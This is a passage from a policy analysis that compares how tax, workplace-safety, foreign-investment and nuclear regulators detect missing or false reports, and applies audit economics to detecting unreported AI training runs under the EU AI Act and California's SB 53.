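Research on workplace safety avoids some of these problems because it measures whether inspections prevented injuries rather than whether inspectors found violations. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied an OSHA program that listed dangerous workplaces and chose some of them at random for inspection. Because the choice was random, later differences in injuries between the workplaces chosen and those not chosen could be attributed to the inspections.

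On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. Using machine learning, the researchers estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to reduce injuries the most.

OSHA could have done nearly as well by choosing the workplaces where it expected the most injuries. This is encouraging for regulators, because they can predict injuries from ordinary records, whereas estimating the effect of an inspection requires an experiment in which they leave some dangerous workplaces uninspected.

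The 9 percent reduction comes from a randomized comparison, but the doubling comes from a simulation. OSHA did not use the model to choose which workplaces to inspect and then count the injuries. The random assignment also included only workplaces that OSHA already considered dangerous, so the gain may differ among workplaces in general.

Errors in the records a model uses, such as injuries that employers leave out, can also make its scores wrong. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone also sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules, and suggests looking for other warning signs, such as financial trouble.

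### When scores beat simpler rules

A score is most useful when a regulator has many similar cases with known outcomes and no single fact reveals a violation. DIF, which draws on thousands of random audits, was built for this situation.

A rule may be better when one fact already needs explaining, such as a large loss from a business with no income or a balance sheet that changes overnight. Staff can apply it without training data. TIGTA suggested that the IRS could combine the two methods by using a rule to pick out a group of risky returns and then using DIF to decide which to audit first.

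Wage earners are easy to assess by either method, and the IRS often needs neither because it can match their returns to employers' reports. They also file millions of broadly similar returns, so an odd one stands out. Large partnerships have few close peers, so a model may flag one because its business is unusual, while a scheme that many partnerships share may look normal. A partnership's return also shows only one layer of a structure that may have hundreds of thousands of partners, and the error may be in another layer.

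More audits would not entirely solve this problem. Audits of large partnerships take years, so the tax law or the partnerships' methods may have changed by the time the results arrive. Like DIF, a model trained on those results would tend to give low scores to returns with the kinds of error that auditors miss.

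## How do regulators find those who never reported?

Regulators find missing reports by comparing the ones they receive with separate evidence of who should have filed. They cannot use audit scores for this, because a score is calculated from a filed report. Finding non-filers is easiest for tax agencies, because employers and banks tell them who earned money, and hardest for nuclear inspectors, because a state that builds a secret plant has a strong incentive to keep it out of all records.

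### Tax returns that never arrive

TIGTA's *Agencywide Coordination Could Enhance the IRS's Approach to Nonfilers* (2026) describes an IRS computer program that looks for two groups: people who filed last year but not this year, and people whose third-party reports suggest that they had to file. A nurse whose hospital reports $70,000 in wages but who files no return would fall into the second group. Reports of interest and dividends can also reveal a non-filer, according to Tax Notes. The IRS uses the same third-party reports to check filed returns.

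For tax year 2022, the program identified 14.7 million potential non-filers, up from 8.8 million for 2015. About 123,000 of them had incomes of $400,000 or more. Some of the 14.7 million probably had no duty to file. During the pandemic, many people who did not normally need to file did so to claim stimulus payments, then stopped when the payments ended. TIGTA gives this as one reason the count rose from 11.0 million for 2020 to 14.5 million for 2021. Comparing one year's filers with the next year's cannot distinguish these people from tax evaders.

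The IRS first sends a notice asking for the return, then a final notice if nothing arrives within about eight weeks. In fiscal years 2017 through 2025, it sent 8.7 million first notices and received 1.1 million returns after them, about 13 per 100 notices. The 5.7 million final notices brought in about 5 returns per 100. If both notices fail, the IRS can assign the case to a collection officer or prepare a return itself from the third-party reports.

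People with high incomes responded more often. In February 2024 the IRS began writing to high-priority non-filers, nearly all of whom had incomes of at least $400,000. By June 2025, 27 percent of the 111,566 cases that TIGTA reviewed had ended in a return or a tax assessment, with an average of $30,654 in additional tax. The IRS had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these people would have filed late anyway.

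Third-party reports are much better at revealing that a return is missing than at showing how much tax the person owes. In 38,824 cases that had stalled after the first notice, the reports implied about $15.7 billion in unpaid tax. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) estimated that moving these cases forward would bring in only about $321 million. It expected most of the cases to remain unresolved, and the $15.7 billion doesn't account for deductions and credits that the taxpayers could claim.

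The IRS also has to know who has already filed. In 4,918 cases, about 4 percent of those in which it sent a first notice, the taxpayer had already filed. Two thirds of these returns were on paper, and in 1,433 cases the IRS took more than a year to record the return.

The IRS misses people who are paid only in cash, and it fails to pursue many of the non-filers it does find. In fiscal year 2023 it planned to send 1.1 million first notices but sent only 71, because it had paused the program during the pandemic. In March 2024, short-staffed managers asked to delay the second notice. This stalled 38,824 cases, and nobody lifted the hold until March 2026.

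IRS officials generally put unpaid bills ahead of unfiled returns because the agency has 10 years to collect a bill but can pursue an unfiled return at any time. However, new non-filers appear every year, and TIGTA warns that this makes the IRS less likely ever to pursue the old ones.

Even very large omissions may have few consequences. Bloomberg Government's *Watchdog Slams IRS Effort on Foreign-Asset Reporting Scofflaws* describes 241 taxpayers who failed to report foreign assets averaging $377 million each. The IRS generally sent them educational letters that required no reply, and it charged none of them the initial $10,000 penalty for non-filing. The IRS responded that TIGTA, which had reviewed the cases, overlooked basic aspects of the agency's enforcement work.

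### Foreign investments that nobody notified

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in US businesses for national security risks. Buyers must notify it of some deals, such as certain investments in critical technology, but most filings are voluntary. A "non-notified" transaction is one that the parties did not file, whether or not they had to.

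CFIUS has no equivalent of the wage statement, so its staff search for unreported deals themselves. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists their sources, including commercial databases, news reports, public tips, referrals from other agencies and classified intelligence. That year the committee identified thousands of potential non-notified transactions and pursued a small fraction of them. The 2024 figures come from two law firms' reviews, Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*.

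| Non-notified transactions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated to decide whether to open an inquiry | 98 | 90 |
| Official inquiries opened | 76 | 62 |
| Filings that CFIUS requested | 12 | 9 |
| All resulting filings, including voluntary ones | 17 | 11 |

All four counts fell in 2025, and Clifford Chance suggests that the government shutdown may have contributed. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, CFIUS investigated fewer than 5 percent of the deals it identified.

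The 62 inquiries led to only 11 filings, but the other 51 were not necessarily false alarms. Many deals fall outside the committee's powers or pose too little risk to justify a full review, and staff often cannot tell until they ask. An inquiry takes much less work than a review, so CFIUS can make many that don't lead to a filing. In its annual report, CFIUS describes transactions found this way as among the most complex it considers.

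Few CFIUS cases end in a finding that someone broke the rules. In 2025 the committee issued two formal determinations that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing. Other parties reported possible failures of their own, which the committee was still investigating.

The law gives investors a strong reason to file even when they don't have to. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that CFIUS can call in an unfiled deal at any time. The president can order a foreign owner to sell, so a buyer who doesn't file may have to give up a company years after paying for it. A buyer who files and gets approval is generally safe from a later review.

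The main weakness of this kind of search is that it finds only deals that leave a trace, such as news coverage. A small private investment made through several funds may leave none. The annual report does not explain how staff narrow thousands of deals to 90, or give results from any check of the deals they set aside. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate how many risky deals CFIUS misses.

### Missing and suspiciously low injury records

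OSHA has a fair idea of which workplaces failed to send an injury summary, so it can inspect a random sample of them. The duty to report depends on a workplace's size and industry, which the agency can often learn from other sources.

OSHA's current directive took effect in May 2025 and expires after two years unless the agency replaces it. It was still in force in 2026, according to OSHA's *Directives Search*. OSHA draws its sample of non-responders from employers that sent no summary for 2023, so it may visit an employer several years after the omission.

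Before a visit, the local OSHA office checks that the workplace had to report. If the employer shows when the inspector arrives that it submitted the data or was exempt, the inspector must end the inspection. Otherwise, the inspector carries out a full inspection, which under the directive includes reviewing three years of injury records, walking through the workplace and looking for hazards. An employer that withheld its summary therefore risks penalties for more than the missing form.

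At workplaces in the low-rate sample, inspectors can compare the employer's injury summary with its injury log and individual incident reports. If a manager kept an injury out of all three, the records will match, and inspectors will have to learn about it from employees.

It is hard to judge how well either sample works because OSHA's results for the program's 652 inspections do not show non-responders or low-rate workplaces separately. With so few inspections, the chance that a missing summary leads to a visit is probably small for most employers. OSHA also can't sample a business it doesn't know about or wrongly believes is too small to report.

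### Undeclared nuclear sites

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. Each state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Inspectors then measure the material, check the seals on containers and review camera footage.

*Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that safeguards checks are meant to show whether a state's declaration is both correct and complete. Weighing the declared uranium can show that the declaration is correct but not that it is complete, because the state may have more uranium somewhere else.

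Iraq exposed this problem in 1991. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research center near Baghdad, and reported no diversion of declared material. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Satellite images and a defector helped them uncover a large secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits.

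In 1992 the IAEA's governing board confirmed that the agency could request a special inspection of an undeclared site and use outside information, including intelligence from member states. The following year, the agency asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a broader set of powers, the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of uranium. IAEA analysts compare the declarations with satellite images, trade data and scientific papers to find contradictions, such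 as a state that imports specialized equipment but declares no facility that would use it.

Inspectors used this wider access in Iran. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad as a secret nuclear site. Inspectors visited it and two other undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all three, according to a June 2025 IAEA statement. A summary of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency later judged Turquzabad and two other sites to have been part of an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. The particles were therefore still useful evidence more than 15 years after the program ended.

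Checking for undeclared activity takes much longer than checking declared material. The IAEA draws what it calls the "broader conclusion" when it has enough evidence that all of a state's nuclear material, not just the declared part, remained in peaceful use. *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that for 2025 the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force.

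A state without the broader conclusion is not necessarily under suspicion. The IAEA could not reach that conclusion for Ukraine because the war with Russia prevented inspectors from checking some declared material, though they found nothing to suggest a weapons risk.

The system's main weakness is that inspectors need the state's permission to enter. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had still not let the IAEA inspect it by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). War made access harder, and the IAEA stopped all inspections in Iran in February 2026. By early June it had carried out only one since then, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2026).

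### A list and a cheap question

All four regimes draw on evidence that does not depend on the missing report, but the quality of that evidence varies widely. The IRS often has a person's name, address and income. OSHA has a list of workplaces sorted by size and industry. CFIUS has a large collection of deals, and its lawyers must work out which ones it has the power to review. The IAEA knows which states have to make declarations, but it has no independent list of their nuclear sites, so it has to infer the existence of undeclared sites from scattered evidence.

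Even the best of these lists contains errors, so all four agencies can start with a less expensive step than a full investigation. The IRS sends a letter, and CFIUS staff ask about a deal before requesting a filing. An OSHA inspector visiting an employer can accept proof that it already submitted its data. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally gives a state a chance to explain an inconsistency before inspectors ask for access. In the 4,918 cases where the IRS wrote to people who had already filed, sending an agent would have cost much more.

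A letter of inquiry takes little effort to send, but it works only if the recipient expects the regulator to follow up. At the end of 2025, the IRS still had 33,757 high-income cases waiting after the first notice, and anyone who had ignored that notice for almost two years had little reason to worry about it.

Random checks are less useful here than for filed returns. OSHA could inspect a random sample of the non-responders on its list to estimate how many have serious hazards, but it would learn nothing about employers missing from the list. An agency can therefore measure the precision of its search for non-filers much more easily than its sensitivity.

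### Which case is closest to a hidden training run?

The closest parallel is undeclared nuclear work, especially Iraq's work at Tuwaitha. An AI regulator would probably know the developer already and might know where its data centers are, but it would not know that one of them had been used for an unreported run. A data center looks much the same whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, so the regulator would have to piece together indirect evidence, such as cloud, chip and power records.

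The comparison with IAEA inspections is imperfect in two ways. Uranium particles can remain on a wall for years, while much of the direct evidence of a training run is computer files that the developer can delete. But the IAEA needs a government's cooperation, whereas an AI regulator can use domestic law to demand documents from a company in its own country. In this respect the regulator would be more like CFIUS, which also deals with a fairly small number of companies and can ask questions before it makes a formal demand.

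CFIUS is also the better comparison once a developer has released a model. The release is public, like the announcement of a merger, so the regulator knows a training run took place and only needs to find out whether it was large enough to report. If the developer uses a model only inside the company, the regulator has no public release to start from.

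## What happens when firms know they are being scored?

Firms that know how a regulator picks reports to audit can change what they report. An audit rule therefore affects how many violations occur as well as how many the regulator finds. Economists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly with tax as the example. Some of the rules they favor, such as auditing people who are almost certainly honest, look wasteful at first.

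### When concealment pays

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a rational choice, according to Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article about later work on the subject. The offender weighs the gain against the chance of punishment and its severity. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this gives a simple condition:

Conceal if gain > probability of detection × penalty

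Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to tax in 1972. They treated hiding income as a risky investment that pays off if the tax agency misses it and loses money if the agency finds it. People who dislike risk will hide less than the simple condition implies.

The EU can fine an AI developer up to 3 percent of its annual turnover, or €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion. If that developer thinks it has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most €30 million. If reporting a training run would delay a release by a month and cost the developer 5 percent of that month's turnover, or about €42 million, concealment would be cheaper than reporting. The regulator would need at least a 14 percent chance of detection to deter it.

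The 10 percent, the delay and the loss are all assumptions, but they show which gains matter. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. With a €300 million fine, the expected penalty would exceed that cost if the chance of detection were just over 0.1 percent. A large developer would therefore need a bigger motive than saving on paperwork, such as an earlier release or keeping a project secret from competitors. Penalties are much smaller under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which sets them at up to $1 million, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). A fine of that size would not outweigh a gain of several million dollars, even if detection were certain.

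The condition also suggests that a government could save money by auditing less and punishing more. As the Caltech article points out, the most efficient tax system by this logic would torture and hang cheats. Real laws cap penalties, so once penalties reach the cap, the regulator can strengthen deterrence only by making detection more likely.

### Auditing the low reports

Early models assumed that everyone faced the same fixed chance of an audit. In *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985), Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde let the chance depend on the income a person reported. Under their cutoff rule, the agency announces that it will audit everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody else.

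Suppose a tax agency audits everyone who reports income below a cutoff of $50,000. A person who earns $80,000 can safely report $50,000 but not $30,000. A person who earns $40,000 reports it truthfully, because an audit is certain. The agency therefore audits only honest people. These audits bring in no money, but without them the person earning $80,000 could report almost nothing. Reinganum and Wilde found that a cutoff rule always does at least as well as random audits.

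The rule suits compute thresholds because a developer that wants to avoid the extra duties has to report a figure below the threshold. If the regulator checked every filing below 10^25 FLOP, and its checks were accurate, no developer above the threshold could gain by understating its compute. But the regulator would also have to check many small developers far below the threshold.

A cheaper version would check only filings that report between, say, 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. To stay below the threshold without being checked, a developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to report less than half the true figure. Some developers might do that, so the regulator would also need random checks below the band. It would also have to require filings from developers below the threshold, or it would have no low reports to check.

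Evidence from Spain suggests that filings would cluster just below a threshold that triggers closer scrutiny. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) studies a Spanish tax unit that monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. Firms clustered below that figure to avoid stricter enforcement, especially in sectors where transactions leave more records.

A filing just below a compute threshold could be accurate. A developer might plan a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below it, which may undermine the purpose of the rules without breaking them. A check would confirm the figure, and the regulator would have to count the flag as a false positive.

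### Why the threat has to be credible

Cutoff rules require an agency to keep auditing people it expects to be honest, but an agency that wants revenue would be tempted to stop. Later models therefore assume that the agency audits only when it expects to gain.

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, give formulas for how often taxpayers lie and how often the agency audits them. Suppose half of all taxpayers have high incomes, and each can save $10,000 by reporting a low one. Anyone caught pays the $10,000 plus a $10,000 fine, and an audit costs the agency $1,000. If nobody lied, the agency would stop auditing, and then everyone with a high income would lie. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior when the agency audits half of the low reports and about 5 percent of high earners lie. At those rates, lying gains nothing on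 average, and the average audit recovers exactly what it costs.

In this example, the threat of an audit keeps most high earners honest, and 95 percent of audits find nothing wrong. A high no-change rate can therefore also be a sign that deterrence is working.

The balance can collapse if the agency runs out of auditors, because each developer that lies then lowers the others' chance of being investigated. Suppose an AI regulator can investigate one suspicious filing a year, and developers gain from concealing a training run if the chance of an investigation is below 25 percent. If three developers submit suspicious filings, each faces a 33 percent chance, but if five do, the chance drops to 20 percent and all of them can gain from lying.

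In a model by Graetz and colleagues, when the agency can't fund all the audits it wants to make, the usual result is that everyone who can gain from lying does so. This prediction is extreme because the modeled taxpayers are identical and care only about money. But the IRS has had a real shortage of this kind. According to figures they cite, IRS matching identified 9.4 million cases of under-reporting in 1979, and the agency investigated 3.6 million.

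### Auditing past violators more often

Many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered one explanation. In his scheme, the regulator divides firms into an ordinary group and a target group, which faces more frequent inspections and higher fines. A firm caught violating in the ordinary group moves to the target group, and it can return only after an inspection finds it in compliance.

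Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme on 114 students. One version used these numbers, in experimental dollars:

| | Ordinary group | Target group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine per round | 10 | 150 |
| Cost of complying per round | 200 | 200 |

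A firm that considered only the current round would violate in both groups. But suppose a target-group firm that passes an inspection has a 90 percent chance of returning to the ordinary group, and the firm gives each round 90 percent as much weight as the one before. By Harrington's formulas, a firm that always violates in the target group can expect total costs of 1,500, while one that complies until it returns to the ordinary group and then violates again can expect about 877. The prospect of lighter treatment makes compliance worthwhile. Without it, the regulator would have to inspect 67 percent of the time to make firms comply with a fine of 300.

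The students responded less sharply than the theory predicts. They complied 63 percent of the time in the target group, where the theory predicts 100 percent, and 11 percent of the time in the ordinary group, where it predicts zero. As the theory predicts, violations were more common when the chance of release was only 10 percent.

The scheme could still work if developers filed only a few times a year. A developer that files twice a year and faces the inspection rates in the table would wait an average of two and a half years for its first inspection in the ordinary group, and about a year for one once in the target group. With the other numbers unchanged, it would still comply in the target group unless it gave costs at the next filing less than half the weight of costs today. Ordinary interest rates would not lead it to discount future costs that heavily, but a belief that the next model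 will decide who wins the market might.

A more serious problem is that the scheme tolerates violations in the ordinary group. With the numbers in the table, a firm would comply in only about 31 percent of rounds over the long run. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that dividing firms into groups gives no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance, because the expected fine must exceed the cost of complying even in the ordinary group. Harrington's scheme might therefore suit late or careless paperwork, but it is a poor way to prevent hidden training runs, since even one could be dangerous.

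Mistaken findings are another risk. Cason and Gangadharan describe a related scheme with a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. If inspectors sometimes wrongly find violations, every firm eventually ends up in that group.

The kind of audit also affects what firms do afterwards. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits generally made taxpayers more compliant, but audits by mail sometimes made them less compliant. One possible reason is that a superficial check shows taxpayers how little the agency can see. An AI regulator that relies on written questions could have the same problem.

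### Lower penalties for firms that come forward

A regulator can also encourage violators to report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that this doesn't weaken deterrence if the penalty for confessing equals the expected penalty for not confessing. In the earlier example, a developer that expects a 10 percent chance of a €300 million fine would pay €30 million, or slightly less, if it came forward. The average penalty is about the same either way, but the regulator no longer has to investigate those who confess. A risk-averse developer also benefits, because it pays a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

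The right discount depends on how likely the regulator is to find the violation anyway. It should be small if investigators already have strong evidence, but it has to be larger if audits often miss violations. If the 10 percent is the chance of an audit, and audits detect only 60 percent of hidden runs, the expected fine falls to €18 million, so a developer would not volunteer to pay €30 million.

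Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why people may still not confess. The discount may be too small, or they may underestimate the chance of detection. Some do not know they have broken a rule, which could easily happen with training compute because there is no standard way to count it.

Discounts that are too generous can do harm. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, model companies that break the law because it pays even after fines. In their model, a deep discount makes misconduct more profitable, so companies may do more of it before they confess, and total harm can rise even if the misconduct ends sooner. Admati and colleagues are skeptical of recent US policies, including one that federal prosecutors in New York announced in 2026. It lets companies avoid prosecution and fines if they report fraud and make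 reasonable efforts to compensate victims, even when senior leaders took part.

The two papers are compatible because Kaplow and Shavell's discount leaves the expected penalty for a violation unchanged, whereas a full pardon removes it. A developer that expected a full pardon could hide a run, release the model, and confess once it had gained a lead over its competitors. An AI regulator could reduce this incentive by offering the discount only to developers that come forward before release.

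### Secret scores and random draws

Unlike a cutoff rule, which works because everyone knows it, a score like DIF works partly because filers do not know the weights, as the example of the designer's car expenses showed. But secrecy also weakens deterrence, because a firm cannot respond to a threat it does not know about.

Developers can learn what raises their score even if the scoring method is secret. A developer that files repeatedly can see which filings lead to questions and avoid whatever they had in common. Random audits make this harder because a developer cannot be sure that a high score triggered an audit. They also mean that a developer with a low score can still be audited. With a 5 percent random audit rate, a developer that had learned to keep its score low would still face an expected fine of up to €15 million in the earlier example, assuming the audit found the violation.

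Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated how much a firm gains from knowing the audit schedule in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*. A simulated firm reported a performance figure 12 times, and the auditor checked four reports chosen at random. When the firm knew which four, it reported those honestly and overstated the other eight by five percentage points, and the auditor never caught it. When the firm didn't know, the auditor caught it in all 30 runs, whether it overstated every report or guessed which ones would go unchecked. On average, the auditor caught it by about the second or third report.

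Burnat and Davidson programmed the firm's tactics and gave it no profits or fines to weigh, so their simulation does not show how real companies behave. It does show that keeping the draw secret can be enough to counter those tactics. A regulator could publish the audit rate and the method of drawing, keep the result secret until firms have filed, and then let outsiders verify that it followed the method.

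The firm could also avoid being caught by supplying weaker evidence. When it based its figure on 100 cases instead of 1,000, the auditor's margin of error grew from about 3 points to about 10, so a five-point overstatement passed even when the auditor checked it. The auditor stopped this by flagging any report based on fewer than 500 cases. A developer could likewise submit a vague compute estimate, hoping for a wider margin, so a regulator should set a minimum standard of evidence. Like the 500-case rule, that standard might also flag honest firms that have little data.

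Publishing a selection rule can improve compliance. Under Italy's Sector Studies, small firms used official software that showed how much revenue the tax agency expected from a business like theirs. Firms that reported at least that amount were safe from audits under the system. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) analyzed more than 26 million of these filings and found that many firms reported almost exactly the expected amount. It estimated that disclosure raised average reported revenue by 6.3 to 7.7 percent compared with keeping the figures secret.

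That estimate comes from a model, because Italy did not run a secret version for comparison. Disclosure gives firms below the expected figure a reason to report more, but it also lets firms above it safely report less. In a later version with the same title, Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori set out when a published threshold can beat a secret, uniform audit rate.

The Italian system gave each firm its own target, whereas a compute threshold is the same for everyone and gives developers a reason to report less compute. A regulator could follow the Italian system more closely by estimating each developer's compute from its chips and cloud contracts, then announcing that it will question any lower figure. The estimate would need to be fairly accurate, because developers that used more compute than estimated could report the estimate without being questioned.

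A secret scoring formula is harder to defend when the regulator oversees only a few companies. Outsiders can compare tax audit rates across income groups because there are millions of returns. With 20 developers, they could not tell whether the formula had singled out one company for good reasons or spared another because of its political influence. An independent inspector with access to the formula and the list of flagged filings could check the selections without revealing the formula's weights to developers.

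### Where AI developers differ from the models

Most of these models count only fines and taxes, but a developer caught lying could also lose customers, staff or government contracts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds such losses to the penalty. In its example, compliance costs 100 million rupees, the fine is 2.5 billion and the damage to the firm's reputation costs another billion, so a firm would comply if its chance of committing a breach and getting caught were at least 2.9 percent.

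For large developers, the damage to reputation could exceed the fine. If that damage cost the €10 billion developer another €1 billion, a 10 percent chance of detection would mean an expected loss of €130 million instead of €30 million. But it would deter developers only if the regulator publishes its findings and customers care about them. Customers that have built their products around one developer's model may stay because switching is expensive.

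Frontier developers also deal with regulators repeatedly and in public, unlike the anonymous taxpayers in the models. A developer caught in one lie can expect doubts about all its later filings. Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* uses game theory to show that repeated contact can sustain cooperation if the regulator punishes evasion but is willing to forgive. Firms must also care enough about future dealings to give up a quick gain. An established company is more likely to do so than one that is about to run out of money or believes it is close to a decisive lead.

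The models usually treat a firm as a single decision-maker, but managers and shareholders may want different things. Fining managers personally may not solve this. Admati and colleagues show that a company can undo the effect by giving managers more shares or covering their fines.

Finally, a developer can influence its chance of being caught. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), also by Burnat and Davidson, models an AI vendor that chooses how easy its system is to audit. The regulator is more likely to obtain usable evidence of harm when the system is easier to audit and when customers monitor it more closely. A developer that wanted to hide a training run could keep fewer logs or spread the work across several sites. Raising the fine for false reports could then encourage it to destroy records, unless the penalty for missing records were just as high.

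## What must AI developers report, and who checks it?

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission when it knows that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can be before training starts. The main US state laws instead require safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports, and neither California nor New York requires a notice for each large training run. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, gained the power to enforce the EU rules on August 2, 2026. It has since questioned more than 30 companies, but no public information suggests that it has checked anyone's compute figures.

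### Notice within two weeks

Article 52 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. The provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will.

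Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 chips on March 1 for a 60-day run that starts on April 1. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example, the run will use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and pass the threshold around April 30. But the developer already knows this on March 1, so its notice is due by March 15, before training starts.

The notice must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition. A developer can argue that its model is unusually harmless for its size, but it still has to notify the Commission. If it doesn't and the Commission finds out, the Commission can classify the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, so competitors and researchers could notice if one was missing.

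### Compute records that stay with the developer

Article 53 requires technical documentation for general-purpose models both above and below the threshold. Under Annex XI, this must include the compute used to train the model, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that recorded 20 days of training instead of the actual 30 would therefore also have to change the energy figure, or the two might be inconsistent.

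The developer keeps these records and hands them over only if the AI Office or a national authority asks. The IRS receives every tax return and can score them all, but the AI Office has to request a compute record before it can look for anything odd in it.

Developers of free, open-source models are also exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. An open-source developer that understated its compute could therefore claim that it had no duty to keep the records that would reveal the true figure, though the AI Office could still ask for other evidence. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which leaves a temporary gap.

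### From an alert to a fine

Suppose a developer releases a model and records its training compute as 7 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model performs as well as rival models trained with several times as much. The developer has sent no notice, so the AI Office may learn of the discrepancy from someone else.

One possible source of flags is the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for suspicion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model.

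The AI Office would probably start with an informal "technical compliance dialogue", which the European Commission describes as its preferred first step. The office has held these dialogues with providers since August 2025. If a dialogue did not settle the matter, the office could send a request for information under Article 91, a formal demand for the Annex XI records or anything else it needs to assess compliance.

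Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself, through an online interface or with access to the source code, if the developer's answers are insufficient or if the office is investigating systemic risk. An evaluation would show what the model can do but not how much compute went into it, because a developer with better algorithms may have needed less.

Article 91 requests go to the model's provider, so the office cannot use them to make a cloud company reveal how many chips it rented out. The articles also do not mention searching data centers. To find a hidden training run, the office therefore depends heavily on records kept by the company it suspects and on what outsiders volunteer.

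Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with €50 million in turnover, the maximum would be €15 million, or 30 percent of turnover. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the Commission can also impose fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. A developer that lied about its compute could therefore face a fine even if its model was below the threshold. In extreme cases, the Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model.

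### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and the count includes later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

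All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk. Center Forward (2026) notes that the law also protects employee whistleblowers.

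Large developers have further duties, some of which cover models used only inside the company. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries could give California its first sign of an unreleased model. However, SB 53 does not require developers to list their training runs or state how much compute each one used.

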